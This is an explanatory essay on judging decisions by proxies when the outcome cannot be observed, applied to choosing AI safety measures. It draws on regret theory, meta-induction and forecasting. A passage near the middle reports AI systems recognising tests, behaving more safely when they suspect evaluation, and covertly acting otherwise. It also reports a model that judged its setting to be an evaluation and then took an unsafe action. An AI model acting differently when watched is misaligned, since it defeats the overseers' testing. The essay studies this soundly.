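# Judging decisions by proxies when the outcome that matters cannot be observed

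## The outcome that matters and the measures that stand in for it

People often have to judge a decision before they can see whether it achieved its purpose. A school board reduces class sizes so that children will do better as adults, but for years it has only test scores to go by. A cancer trial tests whether a drug prolongs life, but its first results are about tumour size. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have all studied when a good result on a proxy is evidence about the outcome that matters.

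The hardest cases are those in which the outcome that matters is never observed, or is observed too late for anyone to learn from it. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) give an example from their own work as AI safety researchers, the question of whether a given intervention on an advanced AI system led to a catastrophe. Nobody has direct observations of this. Developers have test results and some years without a disaster, but Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that success on measures like these gives little guidance without substantive assumptions.

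### The terms

The *terminal outcome* of a decision is the result the decision-maker ultimately wants to secure or avoid, as opposed to anything measured along the way. For the school board, it is how the children's adult lives turn out. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes the usual gap: researchers report that a programme raised test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but what matters is whether the children will find better jobs and stay out of poverty. *Terminal utility* is the value of the terminal outcome, judged by the decision-maker's own final goals. Two parents may foresee the same well-paid career with long hours for a daughter but value it differently, because one cares most about security and the other about time with family.

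A *proxy* is an observable quantity that people use in place of a terminal outcome they cannot observe, as doctors use tumour size in place of survival. Inferring the outcome from the proxy requires a *link assumption*, which is any claim about how the two are related. "Pupils whose scores rise will earn more at forty" is a link assumption, and test scores alone cannot establish it because they contain no information about earnings. The assumption can fail in either direction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, point out that smaller classes may raise earnings through non-cognitive skills that standardised tests do not fully capture, so the scores would miss part of the benefit. They also mention "teaching to the test", which makes scores a poor guide to the long-run effect.

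The remaining terms concern the past. A *track-record argument* is an argument that a method, heuristic or person deserves trust now because of past success. Someone who has walked across a frozen lake every January for twenty years, and sets out again for that reason, is relying on one. The *mechanism* is the process that produced the success, here weeks of hard frost that thickened the ice, and it may not operate this year. The walker also has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. If this December was mild, the two crossings that followed a mild December may be a better class than all twenty, even though they are fewer.

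### Why the outcome goes unobserved

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to inform the decision. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term effects took nine years to observe directly. Online platforms face shorter delays, but these still last longer than their experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Its standard problem is to predict, from seven days of clicks, shares and return visits, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. Delay is the mildest form of the problem, because anyone who waits can observe the outcome and use it to check the proxy before the next decision.

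Rare outcomes are even harder to observe. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of travel bookings, which any one user makes so seldom that a platform needs other signs of intent. Catastrophic failures are far rarer than that. A fault that appears once in 10,000 trials has about a 99% chance of not appearing in a run of 100, and the results will then look the same as those from a system without the fault.

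Sometimes we can also observe an outcome but not what caused it. Suppose a man takes a vitamin every day and lives to 95. To know what effect the vitamin had, we would need to see his life without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and only one of the two happens for any one person. Randomised trials deal with this by comparing averages over many people with and without the treatment. A safety measure meant to protect the whole world has no comparison group, so if ten years pass without a catastrophe, nobody can observe whether one would have happened without the measure.

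Finally, the outcome may leave no one to record it. Cirkovic, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate how often catastrophes incompatible with the existence of observers occur. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way, but accepts that people could not discover in their own past an event that had wiped out all life on Earth. A catastrophe from advanced AI could combine all four difficulties, since it might be decades away, be improbable in any given year, have many possible causes and leave no one to study it.

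### No feedback and no second attempt

Discussions of such cases often fail to distinguish the lack of any feedback on the outcome from the lack of a second attempt after an irreversible mistake. Either obstacle can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) studies the first obstacle in a setting called partial monitoring. In each round, a learner acts and receives a signal that may or may not carry information about its loss, which it never observes. One example is a much simplified spam filter that incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong label. The filter can also answer "don't know" for a loss of c, and only then does it receive a signal that separates spam from ordinary mail. The standard measure of performance is *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had followed the best single method throughout.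 Over n rounds, the filter can hold its regret to roughly √n if c is above zero and at most 1/2, and to roughly n^(2/3) if c is higher. The "don't know" option therefore lets the filter learn, and its average regret per email shrinks towards zero.

Without the "don't know" option, the game is what the literature calls hopeless. The filter now gets the same signal whatever arrives, so it must behave the same way whether all the mail is spam or none of it is. Its expected mistakes in these two cases add up to n, the number of rounds. In at least one case, therefore, it makes at least n/2 mistakes on average, while the best fixed label would have made none. Playing more rounds does not help. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives the general reason, which is that a hopeless game always has several candidates for the best action that the feedback cannot tell apart.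 Even in the learnable version, the filter does not have to discover which signal goes with which outcome, because the game's designer gives it that table at the start.

Mistakes in that game do no lasting harm, since every email is a fresh start. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite situation, which they call "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. It may find out as soon as it acts, but the knowledge is then useless because it cannot go back. They observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

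Because a catastrophe can't be undone, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, rather than adding up rewards as the usual theory does. An agent with a 99.9% chance of safety in every round has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an algorithm either consults a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's way of acting is learnable by ordinary standards, the need for help can fall towards zero over time.

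A mentor solves the problem of having only one attempt because the mentor already knows, at least roughly, which actions are safe. A surgeon who supervises a surgical robot, for example, has learned this partly by seeing operations go wrong. Nobody has seen an advanced AI system cause a global catastrophe or come close to causing one, so the designer of a safety measure may have neither a second attempt nor a mentor who knows what is safe.

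### Separating what tests measure from what they leave open

A short piece of probability theory shows where the missing information sits. Let a be the action under consideration, s a possible result on the proxy, and Y the terminal outcome, expressed as a number. Then

$$E(Y \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, E(Y \mid s, a)$$

The expected outcome of an action is a sum over the possible results of the proxy. Each term is the probability of a result under the action, multiplied by the expected outcome given both that result and the action. The equation is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about the world.

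Testing estimates the first of its two factors, P(s | a), and more testing improves the estimate. The second, E(Y | s, a), is the link between proxy and outcome. Estimating it directly from data requires cases in which somebody recorded the action, the proxy and the outcome together. Athey and colleagues instead combine one dataset that holds treatments and proxies with another that holds proxies and outcomes. To do so, they assume surrogacy (the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies) and comparability (proxy and outcome are related in the same way in both datasets). They prove that these assumptions, together with the assumption that treatment assignment in the first dataset is as good as random, have "no testable implications" in data of that shape. For a catastrophe that has never happened, even the second dataset does not exist.

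Suppose a developer must choose between two safety measures for the same system. The system passes 95 of 100 tests under measure A and 85 of 100 under measure B, and we treat these rates as the probabilities of a pass. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% after a pass and 10% after a failure, whichever measure the developer chose. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595% under A and 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.585% under B, so A looks far safer.

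Now suppose that some of A's passes come from teaching the system to recognise tests. The system behaves well when it detects a test and less well otherwise, so a pass under A is weaker evidence of safety than a pass under B. If the risk after a pass under A is 2% and every other number stays the same, A's risk becomes 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%, and B is now the safer choice.

| Link assumption | Risk under A | Risk under B |
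|---|---|---|
| 0.1% after a pass and 10% after a failure, for both measures | 0.595% | 1.585% |
| The same, except 2% after a pass under A | 2.4% | 1.585% |

The test results are the same in both rows, so they give no reason to prefer one row over the other. Running ten thousand tests instead of a hundred would estimate the pass rates more precisely but would not make the 0.1% and 2% figures any less uncertain. The ranking changes once the risk after a pass under A exceeds about 1.14%. The higher the pass rate, the more the total risk depends on the unmeasured risk after a pass. Failures account for most of A's risk under the first link, but under the second, 1.9 of the 2.4 percentage points come from cases in which the system passed.

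Where people can wait to observe the outcome, they sometimes find that it moved in the opposite direction from the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer checks on content quality. The biggest effect came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry advertisements. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. The workshop's participants mostly thought such reversals were rare and largely confined to changes in quality signals, aggressive monetisation and pricing. They could judge this because some platforms had run experiments long enough to compare early results with later ones.

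The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems behave as the second row supposes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Berglund and colleagues (2025), which found that frontier models can classify transcripts as test or real use well above chance when asked. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing a model's stated suspicion that it was being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research altered a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test.

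In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those where it did not. If that pattern holds more widely, simulated tests understate the rate of unsafe actions in deployment. However, the two groups of episodes may also have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always make the model cautious. In one episode, it identified the environment as a simulated evaluation and considered that refusing might be correct, but it poured after guessing that the evaluation probably called for it.

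## The case for relying on methods that have worked before

When tests cannot show which of two safety measures is better, a developer can ask which ways of making such choices have worked before. People often rely on such records. A hospital may keep a surgical checklist because complications fell after surgeons adopted it, even if nobody is sure which item was responsible. Defenders of this approach can cite theorems that hold however the world behaves, and strategies that would have worked well in the past for people who knew little about what was coming.

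### Weighting methods by their past success

The theorems belong to a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, in which an "expert" is any source of predictions, such as a person, a formula or a computer model. Suppose a shipping company has ten methods of forecasting the next day's wind and does not know which is best, so it starts by giving them equal weights. Each day it uses the weighted average of the ten forecasts, observes the wind, and assigns each method a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). It then multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number η, called the learning rate, determines how quickly a method loses weight when it errs. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes this procedure under the names "exponentially weighted average forecaster" and "Hedge".

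If η is 0.136, a method with the worst possible loss on one day keeps 87% of its weight before rescaling. A method whose total loss is 20 points higher than a rival's has about 7% of the rival's weight.

A simpler rule is to use whichever method has the best record so far, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls "follow the leader". This can fail badly if two methods are right on alternate days and whichever has just taken the lead is always about to fail. Someone using the rule is then wrong every day, while either method alone would be wrong only half the time. Gradual weights avoid this because two methods with nearly equal records have nearly equal influence.

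The standard guarantee comes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). It limits the company's regret, measured here against the best of its ten methods. With N methods, T rounds and a suitable η,

$$\text{average regret per round} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

For ten methods and 1,000 days, the limit is about 0.034. With a thousand methods it rises only to 0.059, so the company can include many doubtful methods. The result holds only if a blended forecast never scores worse than the weighted average of the separate scores, as with squared error.

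The proof is short. Leave the weights unscaled and start each at 1, so that their sum, W, starts at N. At the end, W is at least as large as the weight of the best method alone, which is e^(−ηL*) if that method's total loss is L*. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that a round in which the company's loss is ℓ multiplies W by no more than e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds with a total loss of L, W is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). Putting the two limits on W together and taking logarithms gives

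$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}$$

The first term is the loss from starting without knowing which method is best, and it grows if the company learns too slowly. The second is the loss from overreacting to a method's good or bad luck. For ten methods and 1,000 days, an η of 0.136 makes each term about 17, so total regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a day.

The proof contains no assumption about the wind, so the limit would hold even if the climate changed halfway through or an enemy chose each day's weather to make the company's forecasts do badly. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use no probabilistic model of what the forecaster is trying to predict. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best of the ten methods. If that method has an average loss of 0.6, the company's average loss can be as high as 0.634.

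### A reply to Hume

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue. Logic alone does not guarantee that the sun will rise tomorrow. Defending induction by its past success is circular, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. An argument for a method that rests only on its track record faces the same objection.

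The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can show induction to be reliable without arguing in a circle. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he tries to establish the weaker claim that induction is optimal, meaning that it does at least as well as any available alternative, though it may still do badly. He distinguishes object-induction, which projects patterns in events, from meta-induction, which applies induction to the success rates of methods.

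If a town's fortune-teller predicted rain correctly on 90% of days and its weather service on 70%, someone committed to ordinary scientific forecasting would stay with the weather service. A meta-inductivist would shift weight to the fortune-teller's predictions without having to explain why they succeed, and would eventually shift it back if they began to fail. In the version Schurz prefers, a method receives weight only if it has done better than the meta-inductivist so far, in proportion to the margin.

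Schurz then uses regret theorems like the one above to argue that this strategy is optimal in the long run. In *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) claims that this holds in all possible worlds, including worlds with clairvoyants and worlds with demons who make inductive predictions fail. The claim compares meta-induction only with methods that the person can consult. He concedes that induction may be the "best of a bad lot" in a hostile world.

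The argument so far is purely mathematical. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz adds the empirical claim that object-induction has been more successful in our world than its rivals. For instance, astronomers have predicted eclipses far better than astrologers have predicted wars. A meta-inductivist will therefore favour object-induction. Schurz believes that this avoids Hume's circle, because a theorem justifies giving weight to past success, without assuming that the future will resemble the past. If he is right, we can be justified in following a successful method without a theory of why it succeeds.

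### Reasoners who run out of time

The shipping company is uncertain about the wind, but people are also uncertain about things they could work out with more time to think. Arithmetic already determines whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime, but someone without time to do the calculation may still need a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that produces such probabilities by simulating a betting market.

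Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement proves true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are all the betting strategies a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A slow process of proof settles more and more statements. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

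These traders correspond to the company's ten methods. If a trader finds a pattern that the prices don't reflect, it starts to make money, and the prices have to change until it can no longer profit from the pattern. If no fast strategy can predict the remote digits of π, the price of a bet that a given remote digit is 7 will settle near ten cents.

Expert advice protects a learner against regret relative to a fixed list of methods. Logical induction extends similar protection to every sufficiently fast betting strategy, for a reasoner that cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. But it provides no figure like 0.034. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe its standard as asymptotic, meaning that it applies in the limit of an endless process and guarantees nothing about how good the prices will be by any given date. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

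### Many perspectives or one long chain

Most important decisions lack a large record of scored forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more informal case in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means combining one's best guesses in a single model and accepting whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion, the record of similar organisations and an explicit calculation, and limits the influence of any that are very uncertain.

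Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then applies discounts for doubt. In this example, the thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, making the last cut because charities like the first have a better track record. These discounts leave a quarter of the first estimate and one eight-thousandth of the second. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it can easily be if it counts everyone who might one day live in space. The track record is only one of the discounts, so a large enough initial estimate can outweigh it. A cluster thinker also counts the estimate in the space charity's favour but caps its influence,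 so the choice depends on the signals that inspire more confidence.

One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a single wrong step can ruin a long argument. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's ten-step case for signing up to cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), in which Hanson gave each step a probability of 50 to 80%. If the true probability of one step is 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson has left out an unlikely condition, the calculation is useless. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems generally combine several models and keep any one of them from dominating. He also says that a drunk person who thinks of an excellent argument for jumping from a height should distrust it, however large the promised benefit, because any correction for being drunk would come from the same impaired mind.

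Using several perspectives can be more reliable than following one long chain of reasoning. If a chain has five independent steps, each 70% likely to be sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 17%, though a broken chain can still reach the right answer by luck. If five independent perspectives each favour the better option 70% of the time, a majority of them will favour it 84% of the time.

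Karnofsky also applies this approach to consequences that nobody has thought of. He expects most of a donation's impact to come from such effects, which a calculation cannot list. In his experience, following common-sense morality often leads to unexpected good results, and violating it often leads to unexpected bad ones. He also says that expert opinion is often a good sign of which way the arguments he has not yet considered will point. These are his impressions, and he does not report a count of cases.

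He thinks explicit chains of reasoning are better than cluster thinking for generating new ideas and for understanding a subject deeply. In his view, deep understanding includes the ability to predict well in "radically unfamiliar contexts", where patterns from familiar cases are no guide.

### The altruist of 1800

Brian Tomasik, who writes about altruism and reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. The altruist could not have planned for nuclear weapons or computers, but he might have guessed that it was worth promoting peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone involved. Tomasik thinks this may have been close to the best thing the altruist could do, and infers that the same causes may be among the best ones now.

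The philosopher Nick Beckstead similarly draws on past challenges to support what he calls broad approaches to shaping the future. A broad approach improves people's general ability to deal with problems, for example through better education or cooperation, while a targeted approach prepares for one particular threat. By strengthening these general abilities, people in the past helped later generations with difficulties they had not foreseen themselves.

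The most important considerations may be ones nobody has imagined yet. Both arguments address this worry, while a forecaster's scores do not. People in the past were in the same position, and we can ask which of their strategies look good now that we know more. But this evidence is much weaker than 1,000 scored forecasts. Tomasik's altruist is imaginary, and Tomasik chose both the strategy and the standard of success with hindsight. A fairer record would include all the strategies that seemed wise in 1800, including those that turned out badly.

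### From dice to the far future

A critic may reply that the far future is too unlike 1800, or any other case with a known result, for us to learn anything about it from these records. Michael Dickens answers this objection in "Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess", an essay for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Dickens was responding to DiGiovanni's argument that people who care equally about everyone, including those in the far future, have no non-arbitrary reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni bases this on unawareness, meaning that we have not thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions, or have thought of them only vaguely.

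Dickens places predictions on a spectrum, with dice rolls at the predictable end, geopolitical events in the middle, and the effects of our actions on the far future, which we can barely predict, at the other end. He argues that geopolitical forecasters already face the problem that supposedly rules out beliefs about the far future. They cannot list everything that affects the outcome, and something may happen that never occurred to them. Nobody has a general theory of why political events are predictable, yet some forecasts are more accurate than others.

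DiGiovanni points out that there is no direct evidence that the best forecasters are well calibrated about the far future. Dickens replies that their results up to 2025 are not direct evidence about 2027 either, since 2027 will also be unprecedented in many ways. Anyone who trusts them about 2027 already accepts evidence from cases that are not exactly alike. He gives the example of eating a sandwich, which relies on the same kind of evidence because nobody has eaten that particular sandwich before. Dickens sees no barrier to using such evidence for the far future too, as long as we recognise that it is much weaker there.

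People who argue about the risks of AI already use imperfect comparisons. Dickens notes that pessimists point to how less intelligent beings have fared against intelligent adversaries, while optimists point to the nearly steady gains in welfare from technology. He thinks both comparisons provide some evidence. This settles little by itself, because they support opposite conclusions and the spectrum doesn't determine how much weight to give each.

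Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons before they can state them. Mathematicians can often see whether a conjecture is true when they have no idea how to prove it, and people learned from evidence long before Bayes' theorem appeared in 1763. He hopes that work like logical induction will one day explain how we can reason about possibilities we have not considered. Until then, he would act on his best guess and treat unknown effects as cancelling out in expectation.

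Dickens accepts that the challenge of unawareness remains unsolved. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that his essay made the shortlist but did not win a prize. Clifton and DiGiovanni were two of the three judges, and even the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds.

### What each argument needs

The shipping company's guarantee requires a score for every method after every round. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023), which uses the same theorem, includes this requirement in its set-up, where the learner sees the losses of all the experts after choosing its weights. If the company never found out what the wind had been, it would have no losses to enter and the weights would stay equal. A developer who cannot observe catastrophes caused or prevented could score methods on test results instead, but the theorem would then limit only the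 regret measured by those results.

It also requires many rounds, and the learner must survive its mistakes. For ten methods and a single round, the formula gives 1.07, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, it still allows 33 complete failures that the best method would have avoided. A shipping company might survive 33 bad forecasts, but humanity might not survive a single global catastrophe.

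Schurz's argument has the same requirements, because meta-induction uses observed success rates and is optimal only in the long run. Science's success at predicting eclipses supports using it on other tasks where results keep coming in. That support extends to a task whose results nobody will see only if we first decide that the task belongs with the scored ones, and the theorem does not establish whether it does. In logical induction, the corresponding constraints come from proofs that eventually settle bets and from logical relations between statements.

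Cluster thinking can work without a running score, but it needs perspectives that have proved useful in similar decisions and that don't all make the same mistakes. If the five perspectives in the earlier calculation always erred together, their majority would be right 70% of the time instead of 84%. We can learn from the altruist of 1800 only if his situation resembles ours and enough time has passed to judge how his strategy turned out.

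Dickens's argument requires much less resemblance, but some resemblance is not enough by itself. Suppose a method for choosing between two options was right in 80% of past cases, and there is a 10% chance that the mechanism behind its success still operates. If the method is otherwise no better than a coin toss, it will be right 53% of the time (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%), so the record still helps a little. If the method is right only 40% of the time when the old mechanism is absent, the total falls to 44%, and we would do better to choose the other option. A weak record therefore counts in a method's favour only if we also have some reason to think the method will not mislead us where the resemblance fails.

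## The case that past success needs a separate reason to carry over

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that anyone who expects past success to continue in a new kind of case needs a reason besides the track record itself. They oppose the view that we should choose our rules for forming beliefs and making decisions by asking which ones "win". Their argument about track records has five steps.

1. The theorems that favour successful methods assume that a learner observes the results it cares about. Nobody observes whether an intervention on an advanced AI system caused or prevented a catastrophe.
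2. The theorems also give the learner as many attempts as it needs. Some events would fix the course of the future for good, and no further attempts would follow.
3. Without the theorems, past success is evidence about a new case only if mechanisms like those that produced the success are at work there.
4. Past success cannot be the whole reason for believing that they are. That belief would then depend on the record of our own way of judging such things, and we would need a reason for that record to carry over too.
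5. The reasons must therefore end in principles that people accept on some ground other than performance. One example is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief.

Clifton and DiGiovanni's claim about mechanisms doesn't require a detailed model. They think "go with your gut" is a good rule for judging other people but a bad one for picking stocks, and a rough idea of how intuition works is enough to explain why. Even a forecaster who distrusts models has to choose a reference class. An engineer estimating how long a bridge repair will take looks at other repairs in a similar climate and ignores whether they began on a Tuesday, because she believes that weather delays repairs and weekdays do not. Without some belief of this kind, she would have no reason to prefer one grouping of past repairs to another.

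The regress appears when someone tries to support such a belief with another record. Suppose an investor trusts a fund manager who has beaten the market for eight years. He expects the ninth year to be similar because he believes he is good at telling skill from luck, and he believes that because the managers he picked earlier did well. But those earlier picks are another record, and he needs a reason to think it applies to this manager.

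### What Occam's razor can and cannot do

A perfect record always fits the hypothesis that a method works no better than the hypothesis that it works until tonight and then fails. Occam's razor favours the first hypothesis because it is simpler. But we cannot justify the razor by its own record, as Clifton and DiGiovanni note with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that the razor would stop working after 8 October 2007 fitted all the evidence up to that date. That hypothesis was less simple, but this counts against it only if we already accept the razor.

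Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that Occam's razor can rescue the track-record argument, though they say little about why. The rescue would rest on the claim that "success carries over to new settings" is simpler than any rule with exceptions. The example of the walker on the frozen lake suggests one reason for doubt. "The ice holds every January" is a simpler sentence than "the ice holds after weeks of hard frost", but a simple physical account of how water freezes explains all twenty safe crossings and also predicts thin ice after a mild December. Applying the razor to mechanisms can therefore give us reason to expect a record to end.

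One could also treat "do what has worked" as a basic principle that needs no further support. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this poorly motivated, because success at the goals we can observe is not what we ultimately care about. Consistency doesn't give us a reason to rely on past success either. Philosophers have shown that people whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Avoiding such bets is sensible, but it is compatible with a very wide range of starting beliefs, including certainty that every successful method will fail next year.

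Clifton and DiGiovanni therefore defend their principles much as people defend ethical ones, by reflecting on which they find most compelling. They accept that there may be no fact about which principles are correct. Two careful people could thus draw different conclusions from the same record, and more records of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

### A learner that sees signals instead of losses

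Partial monitoring is the theory behind the earlier spam-filter example. In it, the hidden loss and the visible signal both depend on the learner's action and on an outcome that the environment determines. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) sorts games with finitely many actions and outcomes into only four classes, according to the regret that even the best learner must risk over T rounds.

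| Class | What the learner can find out | Growth of regret | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It needs no information, because one action is never worse than any other | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | It can compare close rivals without using an action that is clearly worse | √T | about 1,000 |
| Hard | It can compare the actions, but only by sometimes using one that is clearly worse | T^(2/3) | about 10,000 |
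| Hopeless | It cannot compare some of the actions, whatever it does | T | about 1,000,000 |

The figures in the last column omit constants that differ from game to game. The earlier proof excluded some games with redundant actions, which Lattimore and Szepesvári later covered.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives apple tasting as an example of an easy game. A grower can taste an apple, which reveals whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable, or sell it untasted. The grower loses 1 for each healthy apple tasted and each rotten apple sold. A seller who learns only whether each customer bought at the posted price is playing a hard game. To compare two prices, the seller may have to try a third that is worse than both. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes these classes by how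 much the player must lose to get information, which is a little in easy games and a lot in hard ones. In a hopeless game, the player cannot get the information at all.

The exact condition concerns differences between losses. Write ℓᵢ(x) for the loss from action i when the outcome is x, and hₖ(x) for the signal that action k would produce. A game avoids the hopeless class if, for every two actions i and j that could each turn out to be the best, there are functions gₖ such that

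$$\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)=\sum_k g_k\big(h_k(x)\big)\quad\text{for every outcome } x$$

The functions turn signals into numbers. If they exist for a pair of actions, the learner can try different actions, add up the resulting numbers and estimate which of the pair does better on average. If they do not exist for some pair, and no action is best whatever happens, regret must grow in proportion to T.

The simplest hopeless game, like the spam filter without its "don't know" option, has two actions that always produce the same signal. Suppose a fair coin decides before the first round which action will have a loss of 1 every time, while the other has a loss of 0. The signals contain no information about the coin, so the learner chooses the worse action with probability 1/2 in each round, and its expected regret over T rounds is T/2.

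Suppose the learner has also seen a hundred earlier games with visible losses, and action A was always the better one. If the cause that made A better in those games also operates in this one, the learner can choose A every time and have no regret. If a new coin toss determines the better action in this game, the record does not help and expected regret stays at T/2. A learner that assigns probability q to the old cause and always chooses A has an expected regret of (1 − q)T/2. The signals in the new game would be the same whether or not the old cause operated, so the learner cannot use them to set q. The choice of q is a link assumption, and it has the same role as beliefs about mechanisms in Clifton and DiGiovanni's account.

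A game can be hopeless even if most of its signals are informative. An example from Bartók and colleagues has six possible outcomes. In order, the losses from action 1 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the losses from action 2 are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The signals identify each of the first four outcomes exactly, but the fifth and sixth produce the same signal.

Suppose that, in every nine rounds, the learner sees the first outcome four times and the ambiguous signal five times. If all the ambiguous cases are the fifth outcome, the total loss over the nine rounds is 29 for action 1 (4 × 1 + 5 × 5) and 34 for action 2 (4 × 6 + 5 × 2). If they are all the sixth outcome, the totals are reversed. The learner therefore cannot tell which action is better, even though it knows everything about the unambiguous rounds. Developers would be in a similar position if their tests identified every ordinary fault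 but gave the same perfect score to a safe system and one that had learned to recognise tests.

Some ways of playing a "hopeless" game are still better than others. In the last example, a learner that always uses action 1 risks a regret of 5 in every nine rounds, while one that tosses a coin each round has an expected regret of 2.5 in either case. Ordinary regret grows in proportion to T for both learners, and Lattimore and Szepesvári list as an open problem finding a measure that would distinguish better from worse play in such games. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions a gentler definition of regret that compares the learner with a target it could reach.

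The theory also assumes that the learner starts with no reason to think one sequence of outcomes more likely than another, whereas people usually know something about how outcomes arise. The theorem rules out getting this knowledge from the signals, but not from other sources.

### Averages over every possible future

Clifton and DiGiovanni also cite the "no free lunch" theorems to support their claim. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved the best-known version, which is that any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when we average their performance over all possible problems.

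A forecaster has answered ten yes-or-no questions correctly and now faces five more. The five answers can come out in 32 different ways, which gives 160 answers to predict in total. Whatever the forecaster predicts, exactly 80 of the 160 will be right, because the answer to each question is "yes" in half of the 32 cases and "no" in the other half. The first ten answers don't change this, so a rival who got all ten wrong will also get 80 right, as will someone who always says "yes".

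The result depends on giving all 32 futures equal weight, which few people would do. Anyone who thinks that whatever made the forecaster right is still operating will give more weight to the futures in which she stays right, so her record will count in her favour. The theorem therefore shows that the value of a record depends on how we weight the possible futures, not that records are worthless.

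### Facts that license an inference

The philosopher John Norton reaches a similar conclusion from examples in science. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that whether we can generalise from past cases depends on facts about the subject matter, not on a universal rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, but a few samples of wax melting at 91°C don't show that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form. Only the first is safe, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

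Because bismuth is an element, a single careful measurement of it tells us a lot about other samples, whereas even a thousand pieces of wax from one factory would tell us very little about wax from another. Developers who want to generalise from tests on today's AI systems to much more capable ones need a similar fact about AI systems. Evidence that a given kind of training produces the same dispositions in systems of every size might provide one. Without such a fact, developers do not know whether their test results will carry over.

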